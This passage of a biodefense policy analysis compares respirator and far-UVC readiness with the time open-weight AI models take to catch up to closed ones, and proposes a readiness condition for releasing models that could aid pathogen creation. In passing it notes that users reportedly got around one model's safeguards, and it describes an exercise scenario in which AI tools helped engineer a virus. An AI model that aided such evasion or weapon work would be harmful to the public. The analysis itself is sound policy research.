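The total cost is roughly $7 billion to $8 billion, and powered respirators for a tenth of the workers account for about three-quarters of it or more. A government could equip the other nine-tenths for about $2 billion and deal with the powered units separately. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that reusable respirators also need only 1.5% of the storage space that the equivalent N95s would.

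It also estimates that employers could maintain the stock for about $3 per worker per year. That is the yearly cost of a $30 respirator that lasts ten years, but it does not cover new filters after five years.

### What governments have bought

Most of this stockpile doesn't exist. Walker and colleagues recommended that the United States begin with 200,000 reusable respirators, about 0.3% of Gryphon's 58 million. These would cost about $10 million and be enough for many of the hospital workers most at risk in the first months. By the end of 2026, no government appears to have announced a purchase of anywhere near 58 million reusable respirators.

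The national stockpile has no specific mandate to hold protective equipment, and the emergency money that once paid for it has run out. States had begun to throw away masks bought in 2020 as they expired. Some of that waste may be unnecessary. NIOSH, the American institute that certifies respirators, tested 3,971 respirators from ten stockpiles, dating from 2003 to 2013, and found that 98% still met its standards for filtration and ease of breathing (*Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators*, 2020). The tests didn't measure fit, though, and a mask with degraded straps will leak even if its filter works.

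California and New York require hospitals to hold one to three months of protective equipment, but most hospitals still meet this requirement with disposables. Philanthropies seem to have paid mainly for research and advocacy. The non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity has published a plan for better equipment. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two-to-three-year campaign to get one government to commit to a stockpile that would last through a six-month worst-case pandemic.

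A country also has to prepare to use the respirators it owns. Walker and colleagues cite research showing that workers clean reusable respirators inadequately when hospitals leave the cleaning to them. Employers normally have to arrange medical evaluations and other checks before handing out elastomeric respirators, and OSHA would need to say in advance which of these rules it would relax. Participants in the 2024 meeting recalled that ventilators from the stockpile arrived with parts missing during COVID-19.

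### How far-UVC works

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at about 254 nanometres, which damages genetic material so that microbes can't reproduce. This light can also burn skin and eyes, so installers have to keep it inside a duct or above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps mostly emit at 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb this wavelength so strongly that it hardly gets past the layer of dead cells on the skin or the outer surface of the eye. A virus is far smaller than a skin cell, so the light still reaches through it. *Far-UVC light* (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018) gives this explanation and reports the first demonstration, using influenza, that far-UVC inactivates airborne viruses.

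The argument that far-UVC light is safe depends on its wavelength, but the usual lamps also emit other wavelengths. According to IUVA's *Far UV-C Radiation*, a paper from the ultraviolet industry's association, up to about 15% of an unfiltered lamp's output can fall outside the main peak. Longer wavelengths can harm skin and eyes, and shorter ones can produce ozone, so lamps for occupied rooms need a filter.

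### Tests in chambers and rooms

Researchers express the effect of the lamps as equivalent air changes, the number of times an hour that ventilation would have to replace the air to remove as many live microbes. If a room already has *v* air changes an hour and the lamps add *u*, the lamps reduce the steady level of live microbes by

*u* / (*v* + *u*).

*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known chamber test. The researchers continuously released a bacterium into a ventilated chamber of about 32 cubic metres with five far-UVC lamps. At the highest setting, the lamps added the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour to the three from ventilation, which reduced the concentration of airborne bacteria by 98.4% (184/187).

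*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of four ceiling lamps in a room where staff were working, cleaning mouse cages. The lamps inactivated more than 99% of a mouse virus in the air. The Danish trial discussed below reports this result as 1,480 equivalent air changes.

That number is hard to reconcile with laboratory work. In Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*, it took 1.2 millijoules per square centimetre to inactivate 99.9% of one human coronavirus. The average light level in the mouse-cage room would deliver about 3 millijoules per square centimetre in an hour. If the coronavirus dies off at a constant rate, this works out at

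(ln 1,000 / 1.2) × 2.95 ≈ 17

equivalent air changes, about one-ninetieth of the 1,480. The difference in viruses doesn't obviously explain the gap, because earlier tests suggested that the mouse virus was at least as hard to inactivate as a coronavirus.

The very high figures may arise partly because they depend on the tiny fraction of virus left alive, where a small difference changes the result greatly. In a room with three air changes an hour, a 99% reduction corresponds to about 300 equivalent air changes and a 99.8% reduction to about 1,500. Anyone planning an installation should use the low figure of 17, which would still cut the live virus in that room by 85%, much more than most buildings could achieve by opening vents.

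The lamps also take time to kill microbes. At 184 equivalent air changes per hour, a microbe survives for about 20 seconds on average, and at 17 it survives for about three and a half minutes. Far-UVC can clean the air that people share across a room, but it does much less for two people talking face to face.

### Trials that counted infections

Cleaner air in a room doesn't necessarily mean fewer infections, because people also catch viruses at close range and in other rooms. Only one far-UVC trial has so far reported infection outcomes, and it is weak. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) followed 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months. Ten homes continued as usual, one got lamps in its common rooms, and one got them in its common rooms and bedrooms.

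| | Residents | Hospital-treated infections | Rate compared with usual care, adjusted for age (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 470 | 600 | |
| Lamps in common rooms | 76 | 12 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.34) |
| Lamps in common rooms and bedrooms | 89 | 78 | 0.69 (0.23 to 2.07) |

The study doesn't show that the lamps caused the 88% reduction, which would be an extraordinary effect. The home with more lamps did much worse than the home with fewer, and the totals include urinary infections, which often come from a person's own bacteria. Each lamp group had only one home, so any other difference between the homes could have produced the result. The home with the fewest infections also cleaned its common rooms every day, while most of the others cleaned less often. The homes were not randomly assigned, and one author is affiliated with the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues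 call the results preliminary and say the pattern suggests bias or chance.

The best evidence from a randomized trial is about conventional ultraviolet light. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, reports a trial in four Australian care homes that switched devices in their common areas on and off in six-week periods over more than two years. Zones with active devices had 227 respiratory infections, and the others had 248. The rate ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.09, so the trial didn't show a reduction in its main measure. A later, unplanned analysis of the weekly trend found 12% fewer infections.

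This result is disappointing for a technology that kills airborne viruses very well in laboratories. Far-UVC may perform differently because it can treat the air where people are breathing. But both technologies are limited because residents also spend time in bedrooms and staff move between rooms.

Better trials are under way. Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024) describe a randomized trial of far-UVC's effect on viral infections over three years in Canadian long-term care homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 conventional UV devices in 12 nursing homes. Some devices contain hidden filters that block the light, so neither staff nor residents know which ones work. The French trial's second winter ended in April 2026, but neither trial appears to have published results.

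### Exposure limits, ozone and cost

International guidelines limit exposure at 222 nanometres to about 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours, and the Danish team kept to that amount each day. An American body of industrial hygienists raised its limits in 2022, to about 160 for the eyes and 480 for the skin. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* (Görlitz, Justen et al., 2023) concludes that the evidence supports using the lamps within existing guidelines. It leaves open how much higher a safe dose could go and calls for long studies at high doses. The answer matters for biodefense because a government might want to turn the lamps up during a severe pandemic.

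Ozone is a separate problem. Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* that ultraviolet light starts chemical reactions in indoor air, which can form ozone and then fine particles. The industry association says that ordinary ventilation can easily control the ozone. The Danish team's first ozone measurements were below its monitor's detection limit, but the team began more thorough monitoring because most earlier studies had used small, empty rooms. The lamps help most in poorly ventilated rooms, which is also where ozone builds up.

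Far-UVC lamps are inefficient. NHS National Services Scotland reports that they turn only 0.5% to 1% of their electricity into far-UVC, so a 15-watt lamp emits about a tenth of a watt. Conventional mercury lamps convert 30% to 40% of theirs into ultraviolet light. Far-UVC fixtures cost several hundred to a few thousand dollars, and makers commonly rate the lamps for thousands of hours. A lamp with a 10,000-hour life would last a little over three years on the Danish common-room schedule, which kept lamps lit for two-thirds of a 13-hour day.

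*Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* presents an assessment by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, whose main criticism of far-UVC is its cost. Founders Pledge estimates that germicidal light of all kinds could reduce airborne spread by 30% to 75%, and recommends that funders support whichever wavelength works best instead of favoring far-UVC. It also warns that installing lamps quickly, without public confidence, could cause a backlash. The Australian trial suggests that even 30% is optimistic for devices installed only in common areas.

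Blueprint Biosecurity is more hopeful, but agrees that the evidence is incomplete. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), it argues that no company can afford the studies that cautious health institutions expect. Without those studies there are no official recommendations, so few people buy lamps and prices stay high. Its March 2025 plan makes ten recommendations, which Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) groups into research, safety standards and long-term implementation. *Lighting The Way* calls far-UVC a near-term tool, which is fair for a clinic that wants to try it, but a country cannot yet rely on it.

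In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency treats germicidal lamps as pest-control devices and doesn't review evidence that they work before they go on sale. A 2023 standard from ASHRAE, the American society of ventilation engineers, lets buildings count disinfected air toward a clean-air target, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. There seems to be no public count of installed lamps, though the two Danish homes had 126 in total.

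### What neither can stop

Respirators and far-UVC lamps do not stop agents that spread through food, drinking water or insect bites. They would have made no difference in 1984, when members of a religious group in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health workers facing a virus that spreads by touch need gloves, gowns and disinfectant more than clean air. Far-UVC can inactivate microbes on a surface, but only where the light falls directly on it.

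Respirators and far-UVC lamps leave people less protected at home, even against airborne viruses. Few families will wear respirators there, and the Danish team turned off the bedroom far-UVC lamps at night because their purple glow could disturb sleep.

### Units, money and years

A reasonable definition of readiness for respirators is one reusable respirator for every essential worker, with filters, a fitting and a way to deliver it within days. Far-UVC has no agreed target. The share of infections that happens in rooms with lamps is a better measure of coverage than floor space, though floor space is easier to count. If each infected person infects three others, stopping growth means preventing two-thirds of transmission. Even perfectly effective lamps would then have to cover the rooms where two-thirds of transmission happens, unless respirators or other precautions prevented some of it.

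The table gives three possible American deployments. The larger lamp program covers a tenth of the country's roughly 9 billion square metres of commercial floor space. Its low estimate uses the Danish density of about one lamp per 16 square metres, and its high estimate uses one lamp per 8 cubic metres, which NHS National Services Scotland derived from a chamber test. The estimates for both lamp programs assume $500 per installed lamp.

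| Deployment | Units | First cost | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators for essential workers | 58 million | $7 billion to $8 billion | 5 to 13 |
| Far-UVC in all nursing homes, including bedrooms | 1.3 million lamps | About $650 million | 3 to 5 |
| Far-UVC in a tenth of commercial floor space | 58 million to 300 million lamps | $29 billion to $150 billion | 10 or more |

The respirator timetable allows two to three years to secure a commitment and three to ten years to buy the stockpile. Walker and colleagues want purchases spread over the products' shelf life, because factories need steady orders. This would mean buying about 5.8 million respirators a year, and the last workers would wait a decade for theirs. Buying everything in three years would protect people sooner but might leave the factories idle afterwards.

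The number of essential workers and the prices of elastomeric respirators are published estimates. The prices of powered units and lamps are guesses, as are all the timetables, and the target of a tenth of floor space is arbitrary. Lamps of the current design may never cost less than about a third of today's price. Solid-state emitters might eventually be 20 times cheaper, but only after five to ten more years of development. The density of lamps alone changes the cost of the largest program fivefold, and nobody can choose the right density until a trial shows how much light it takes to prevent infections.

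## Whether a delay can last as long as the defenses take

Buying respirators for every American essential worker would take at least five years, and a large far-UVC program would take ten or more. A developer can keep its own weights private that long, but this protects people only until someone else publishes a model with the same capabilities, which has lately taken months.

### How far open models trail

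The open-weight lag is how far behind the best closed models the best open-weight models are, measured in time. To measure it, researchers give both kinds of model the same tests and look for the earliest closed model that did as well as the best open one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that the leading open models had been four months behind on average since January. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar calculation with another index.

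*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. It places two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier and describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results.

| Measured by | Test | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the leaders since January | 4 |
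| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Leading open models | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 to nearly seven months behind closed models, depending on who tested it and how. On 70 short exercises run by UK AISI, it matched closed models from four months earlier. UK AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it kept up with one of those models until step 11, then stalled and finished level with a closed model almost seven months older than itself. UK AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But making a virus is also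 a long project, so short exercises may understate the lag in biology.

Epoch's four months may also understate how long open models take to catch up. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* calls the definition of catching up behind that figure generous. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The margins of error are wide enough that the two models could be equal, but under a definition that required the open model to score higher, Kimi K2.6 still hadn't caught up.

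Another problem is that developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the originals.

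The lag between open and closed models has no clear trend. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI's first closed one. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed. Epoch's figure for the general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

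### Why biology may be different

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in dangerous biology. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch's index, so someone could calculate a lag from it, but SecureBio didn't give one when it introduced the index.

The scattered evidence suggests that open models lag closed ones by only a short time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's tests from August 2025, in which gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. Two Chinese open models did about as well. SaferAI later put GLM-5.2 a few months behind on biological tasks. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, which ranks models on biology problems rather than on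 help with weapons, Kimi K3 scored 72.6%, slightly above OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol but below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which both scored 79.3%.

Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. In joint British and American tests, it scored 32% on a benchmark for exploiting browser flaws, according to Anzen Research, a group that audits AI models. The Decoder gives an average of about 76% for the leading American models. A model can nearly match the leading models in one field and be far behind them in another, so its general lag is a poor guide to its lag in biology. UK AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to anything else.

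Refusals can also distort the comparison. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, closed models will look less knowledgeable than they are, and open models' lag behind them will look too short.

The way some open models are trained could make their lag in biology longer. In distillation, developers train a model partly on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model blocks questions about viruses, the model trained on its answers may learn a lot about programming but very little about virology.

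The lag may hardly matter, though, for users without special access, who may already get more help with a virus from an open model than from a more capable closed one. Fable's filters block most biology research, while even the most cautious open model in SecureBio's comparison refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

Open-source specialist tools also lag behind the leading models they compete with. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after it. NTI also notes that more companies now sell biological design services through websites without showing the models or data behind them. Outsiders may therefore find later gaps harder to measure.

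A reasonable allowance for biology is four to 14 months. The low end is Epoch's average, and the high end is double the seven months found in several tests, in case public benchmarks understate the gap.

### Whether the buffer for known pathogens has closed

Toner judged in April 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had begun. She counted from a clear forecast of the ability rather than from proof of it, so later starting points are also defensible. The table adds the lag to four of them.

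| When the ability appeared | 4 months later | 7 months later | 14 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: Toner's judgment | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" | November 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| April 2026: Anthropic applies its CB-1 safeguards to Mythos Preview | August 2026 | November 2026 | June 2027 |
| September 2026: Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 could help make a known weapon | January 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |

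Every date in the first two rows had passed by the end of 2026. For the kind of help that closed models gave in 2025, the buffer has almost certainly run out, and withholding the next model cannot restore it. The near-tie between gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed model fits the earliest date in the table.

It is less clear how much this matters, because the novices in Active Site's laboratory had models from 2025 and mostly failed anyway. Perhaps only the ability to answer questions about viruses has spread, and the ability to coach a beginner through the work came later or not at all. Going by the last two rows, that second buffer is either ending now or has up to a year left.

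There is probably still some time before open models can help with novel agents. Anthropic says no Claude model has reached the CB-2 threshold, so the delay between closed and open models hasn't begun for this capability. If a closed model reached the threshold in January 2027, an open equivalent would follow between May 2027 and March 2028.

### The lag beside the build times

The table assumes that a dangerous new ability appears in a closed model at the end of 2026, and that governments start work promptly on every defense, which they haven't done for respirators and far-UVC. It compares a seven-month lag with the time each defense would still need.

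| Defense | Time needed from the end of 2026 | Multiple of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for federally funded American buyers | About 10 months | 1.4 |
| Screening by all American suppliers | At least 15 months | At least 2 |
| Screening worldwide, on Sentinel's target | 3 to 4 years | 5 to 7 |
| National American outbreak detection | About 3 to 4 years | 5 to 7 |
| Far-UVC in all American nursing homes | 3 to 5 years | 5 to 9 |
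| Respirators for American essential workers | 5 to 13 years | 9 to 22 |
| Far-UVC in a tenth of American commercial floor space | 10 years or more | At least 17 |
| Vaccines within 100 days of an emergency | No completion date | Unknown |

None of the defenses would be ready within seven months. Doubling the lag to 14 months would leave enough time for only the first defense, which does not cover private buyers.

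The error in the lag is therefore less important than it looks, because detection would take three years or more whether open models are four months behind or eight. Developers would have to add more than two years to a seven-month lag to wait for detection, and at least four years and five months to wait for respirators. Whether a readiness condition is practical depends almost entirely on whether anyone can extend the lag by that much.

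### One developer waits

Moonshot, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026. It planned to publish the weights by July 27, and Anzen Research dates their publication to that day. The model was therefore available for 11 days before it became impossible to withdraw. British and American government testers examined it during that time, but their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking, not biology.

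If Moonshot had waited for biodefense, it might have delayed access to a similarly capable open model only briefly, because open developers are so close behind one another. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on June 16, when it was probably the most capable open model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaced it less than six weeks later. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have delayed access to an open model of that quality by less than six weeks. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so withholding K2.6 would have meant a delay of about two months. A company that waits also loses users to a rival in the meantime.

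A leading closed developer has more influence. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best model tomorrow, open models would immediately make up their whole lag behind closed ones. The adaptation buffer exists only because these companies keep their weights private. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes Anthropic's early access for software defenders as an ad hoc success that came about because a single company chose to act responsibly.

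That choice can change when competitors behave differently. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. This policy is sensible for a company that would otherwise be guarding something anyone can download, but it means the first careless release could also loosen the protections on closed models.

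### One country requires waiting

A government can force the developer of a closed model to restrict access very quickly. SecureBio writes that when American officials worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction. It could not have cut off access to Kimi K3 this way once the weights were public.

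The United States also has no procedure for blocking an open release. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but doesn't cover open ones. If Congress created such a procedure, it would apply to American developers, but the open models that score highest in the measurements above are Chinese. A requirement to wait for biodefense would then delay only American open models and leave the most capable ones available.

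Officials have therefore looked for ways to act against the Chinese models themselves. Axios reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese companies it accused of distilling American models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions reports of measures that would make it harder for American companies to use Chinese open models.

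Neither measure would do much for biodefense. Dario Amodei opposes a ban on using the models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and he concedes that it would protect companies like his from competition. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcing a ban would be futile and that the country should prepare for powerful models that anyone can run without guardrails. A ban does seem futile against attackers, because it might keep a bank from running Kimi K3 but would not stop somebody from downloading a copy at home.

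Supporters of restrictions also have other reasons. An article in Just Security points to weak safeguards in Chinese models, smuggled chips and the Chinese military's use of the models. It also acknowledges that open weights protect users from some of these dangers, since people can inspect the models and run them on American hardware. These arguments are about whose models Americans should depend on, and would apply even if none of the models had biological capabilities.

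Amodei would rather lengthen the lag by making frontier models harder to copy, through stricter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Neither measure requires Chinese developers to agree to wait. But The Decoder notes that critics expect chip controls to speed up China's own chip industry, and some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable. If those experts are right, stopping distillation would delay the next Kimi by less than the White House hopes.

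A Chinese requirement to wait would accomplish more than an American one, because Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek would all have to comply. But American companies could still release biologically capable models openly, and many of those companies signed the July letter against restrictions.

### The leading countries agree

If the United States and China both required developers to wait, none of today's leading companies could publish a bio-capable model. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because a company that wants people to use its weights has to put them where people can find them. The two governments are at least talking, and after their summit in May 2026, NTI saw signs that official cooperation on AI and biology was possible.

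An agreement would be hardest to maintain late in the wait. If costs keep falling at the rate suggested earlier, matching a $100 million model would cost about $3 million after three years and $300,000 after five. The two governments would have to persuade other countries to join after three years, and might be trying to supervise individual research groups after five. The agreement would also have to cover further training of models that are already public, since Z.AI made GLM-5.3 that way.

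A model's size is also a temporary obstacle. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

A strict agreement could therefore plausibly last the three years or so needed for detection and wider screening, though neither government has proposed one. Keeping it in place for the ten years needed under the slower respirator timetables would require the kind of intrusive policing that Toner warned about.

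### What a short delay is worth

A delay that ends before the defenses are ready can still save lives. Let *b* be the time a defense takes to build, counted from the day a closed model gains the dangerous ability, *g* the usual lag and *h* the extra delay. People are then exposed to an open model without that defense for

*b* − *g* − *h*.

A short delay helps most when a useful defense is nearly finished. With a lag of seven months and an extra delay of six, the unprotected period for outbreak detection that takes 40 months to put in place falls from 33 months to 27, or by 18%. For respirators that take five years, it falls from 53 months to 47, or by 11%. For a law covering all American DNA suppliers that takes 15 months, it falls from eight months to two, or by 75%.

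Finishing a defense a month early is worth as much as delaying the model by a month. If Congress passed a screening law six months sooner, it would provide the same benefit as a six-month delay without asking any developer to wait.

By the earlier estimate, a year's delay would prevent at most 850 expected deaths if an epidemic killed 100,000 people. A six-month delay would therefore prevent at most 425, though it would prevent far more in an epidemic like COVID-19.

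SecureBio warns that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security when capable and permissive open models are available. This is hard to dispute for abilities that open models already have. Delaying a release helps only if it postpones when anyone can get the ability, so it is most useful for a model that would be the first open one able to help with novel biological agents. Defenders also need access to the model during the delay.

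If modular training worked in a leading model, developers could hold back only its virology knowledge and release the rest of the model. Their rivals would then have less reason to publish first, so the delay might last for years, whereas a delay of the whole model would end within weeks.

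## How readiness would be judged, and by whom

If release waits for defenses, somebody has to decide when the defenses are good enough. Whoever decides needs a way to measure them and the authority to make a developer wait. At present developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, and Özcan and colleagues point out that developers have no shared standards to guide them.

### Four kinds of measurement

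An assessor could judge readiness by counting what a government has bought, working out how many people or orders a defense covers, testing whether the defense works, or asking experts how much risk remains, but each method has a known failure.

| Measure | Example | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money spent, equipment in a warehouse | In 2020 more than 2,000 ventilators in the American stockpile were unusable because a maintenance contract had lapsed |
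| Coverage | Share of DNA orders screened, share of people whose sewage a laboratory tests | American sewage monitoring covered 45% of the population, but most sites would have missed a virus nobody had listed |
| Performance tests | Mock DNA orders, emergency exercises | A 2019 American exercise called Crimson Contagion exposed confusion between agencies and shortages of equipment, which the government had not fixed when COVID-19 arrived |
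| Expert estimates | Forecasts of the yearly chance of an epidemic | Forecasters expected 27% of novices with AI models to finish Active Site's laboratory tasks, and about 5% did |

Performance tests come closest to what a developer needs to know, but the word "exercise" is used for very different events. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes one that NTI ran at the Munich Security Conference, where fourteen senior leaders and experts discussed a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group got materials by posing as a synthetic biology start-up and engineered a virus with AI tools, and 60 million people died. The participants concluded that existing security arrangements could not deal with such a threat.

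That may help persuade governments to act, but the participants in Munich did not test whether a supplier would fill an order placed under a false company name. An exercise should count toward a readiness condition only if someone can fail it.

### How the Global Health Security Index did in COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, the most ambitious attempt to score countries' readiness, came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread. NTI and Johns Hopkins University created it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, using public information about things like laboratories, surveillance and hospital capacity. The United States came first with 83.5, and later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

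*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 preparedness measures, including the index and its parts, with infection and death rates in 177 countries. It adjusted for age, income and other factors that governments could not quickly change. The preparedness measures had no meaningful association with either outcome. Infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted each other and their government. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%.

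The United States scored zero for public confidence in government, according to the GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19*. But the index's overall score is a weighted average, so good laboratories made up for distrust. A readiness condition should require each defense to pass separately, because with an average, a country could offset empty respirator warehouses with excellent sequencing.

Later studies are more favorable to the index. Well-prepared countries counted their deaths more thoroughly, which made them look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this and for age, and finds that a 10% higher score went with a death rate about 10% lower after 300 days, though the true difference could be close to zero or nearly 20%. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in major European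 Union countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but with fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

Much of the remaining link seems to reflect national wealth. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, across 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link was weaker when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. When they tested each of the index's six parts for 2021, only early detection and the general risk environment were significantly associated with lower mortality.

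The index therefore measured something real, but it was a poor guide to which of two similar countries would do better. The GHS Index team accepts that its scores cannot predict how well a country will use the capacities it has. Applying a readiness condition would be harder, because it would mean predicting whether one country could contain an attack of a kind that has never happened. COVID-19 also provides no evidence of how well a fully prepared country would have done, because no country was fully prepared, and the average score was 40.2 out of 100.

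### A specimen condition

Suppose a developer wants to publish a general model that could substantially help a science graduate make a known pandemic virus. Under the condition below, the developer could publish once American defenses and DNA suppliers worldwide had passed every test within the same 12 months. The thresholds are illustrative, though several follow from the tests and proposals described earlier.

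| Defense | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | 300 mock orders for dangerous sequences, from customers with no institution, to suppliers chosen at random worldwide | No supplier ships |
| Outbreak detection | A harmless engineered sequence added to sewage in ten randomly chosen cities, in the amount expected when 0.1% of people have caught a virus | Laboratories flag it within three days in at least nine cities, and a named official decides what to do within two more |
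| Respirators | Unannounced drills on the same day at 100 hospitals, power stations and food warehouses | 90% of essential workers have a fitted reusable respirator within a week |
| Far-UVC and other air cleaning | Meters left running in the common rooms of randomly chosen hospitals and nursing homes | At least ten equivalent air changes an hour in 80% of rooms |
| Vaccines | A yearly practice run in which manufacturers receive the genetic sequence of a virus they did not choose | A batch ready for a first human trial within 60 days |
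| Remaining risk | Forecasts by independent experts, who assume that the weights are public and the defenses have passed | Publication adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people |

The air-cleaning threshold is the least secure, since no trial has shown how much clean air prevents infections. The vaccine threshold is close to the 65 days Moderna took in 2020, for a kind of virus scientists already knew well.

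The last row contains a value judgment. Raising the annual probability of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points adds 100 expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 30,000 if each kills 30 million. Experts can estimate the probability, but they can't determine from their expertise how many expected deaths are acceptable in return for the benefits of an open model.

On the earlier estimates, respirators would be the last physical defense with a known timetable to pass its readiness test, between the end of 2031 and the end of 2039. A government that wanted a shorter wait could drop the respirator test, but it would then be relying on screening and early detection to stop an outbreak.

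### How to pass without being ready

A supplier could pass the screening test by learning to recognize the testers. The test also uses customers with no institutional affiliation, while the attackers in the Munich scenario posed as a company. Testers could set up false companies, but these would need to be as convincing as any a well-funded group could create.

Repeated attempts are a less obvious problem. Suppose that the sewage system really detects an outbreak of this size only 70% of the time. Its chance of succeeding in at least nine cities out of ten is

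10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 15%.

If officials can try five times and report only the best result, their chance of passing rises to

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%.

The assessor would therefore have to register every attempt in advance and count the failures.

Other tests depend on small choices in the rules. Hospitals that expect a drill can borrow respirators from their neighbors, so the drills are unannounced and all happen on the same day. Building managers might switch on their lamps only for an inspection, so the meters have to run all the time. Choosing a familiar virus can make the vaccine test easy, and the choice of forecasters can influence the estimate of remaining risk.

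### How the condition becomes obsolete

A country could pass honestly and still find that its test results had lost their meaning. In the earlier formula, an attack succeeds with probability (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d* × *r*), where *s*, *d* and *r* are the chances that screening, detection and protective equipment work. Say that the tests correspond to 99% for screening and 90% for detection. Equipping essential workers does not protect everyone else, so assume only 50% for containment. The attack then succeeds

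0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55%

of the time. If a later AI tool helps attackers disguise their orders and screening drops to 50%, the figure becomes 27.5%, which is 50 times higher. None of the respirators or sewage laboratories has to get worse for this to happen.

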